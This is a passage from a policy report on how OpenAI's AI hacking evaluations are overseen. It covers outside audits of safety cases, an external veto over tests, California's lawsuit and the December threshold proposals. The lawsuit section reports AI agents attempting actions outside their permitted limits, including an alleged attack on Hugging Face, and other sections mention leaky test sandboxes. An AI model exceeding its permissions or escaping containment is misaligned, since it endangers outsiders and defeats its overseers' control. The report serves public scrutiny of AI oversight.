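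Transluce can act indirectly by taking a concern to the Safety and Security Committee. This might work well for a weakness that has existed for months, but it would be too slow for an evaluation that starts tonight. The committee's clearest powers also concern releases rather than evaluations.

Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Checking this might be the most valuable thing an outsider could do for evaluations, and it would take little technical skill. An assessor could choose 50 recent hacking tests at random, ask to see the approved safety case that OpenAI now requires for each, and ask who approved it and when. If five tests had started before their safety cases were approved, the assessor would have found a problem that no study of the model's behaviour would reveal.

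An outsider with a veto over individual tests would face the same difficulties as a veto holder inside the company, and would also have to be available whenever a test was about to start. Independence from the company doesn't guarantee good judgement about containment either, since AISI, a government body, left its own tests connected to the internet. But a company can't easily claim to represent the strangers a breach would harm, and nobody outside the company can currently block a test on their behalf.

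### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, criticises OpenAI's culture in his November lawsuit and alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The alleged number depends heavily on what the state counts as an incident. In a company that runs thousands of tests, 80 cases of agents trying something outside their permitted limits would be much less surprising than 80 break-ins at other companies.

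A lawsuit could reveal more than any voluntary arrangement, because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and make its staff answer questions under oath. This evidence might show who approved the July restart. A court can also order a company to change its practices. But lawsuits take months or years, so the more likely benefit is that managers who expect to explain one decision in court will take more care over the next.

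### The December proposals

Around 1 December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published ideas for legislation on the pace of development of the most advanced AI. A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to Infocom, a Greek technology publication. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards when a model was about to pass an agreed threshold.

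This could work like a permit for building a more capable model. But OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, so it does not settle who could refuse the permit. It also concerns a model's overall ability, so a company could still run a hacking test in a badly sealed sandbox if the model were well below the threshold.

Outsiders would have trouble checking the threshold too. OpenAI wants to base it partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the improvement a model gets from reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.
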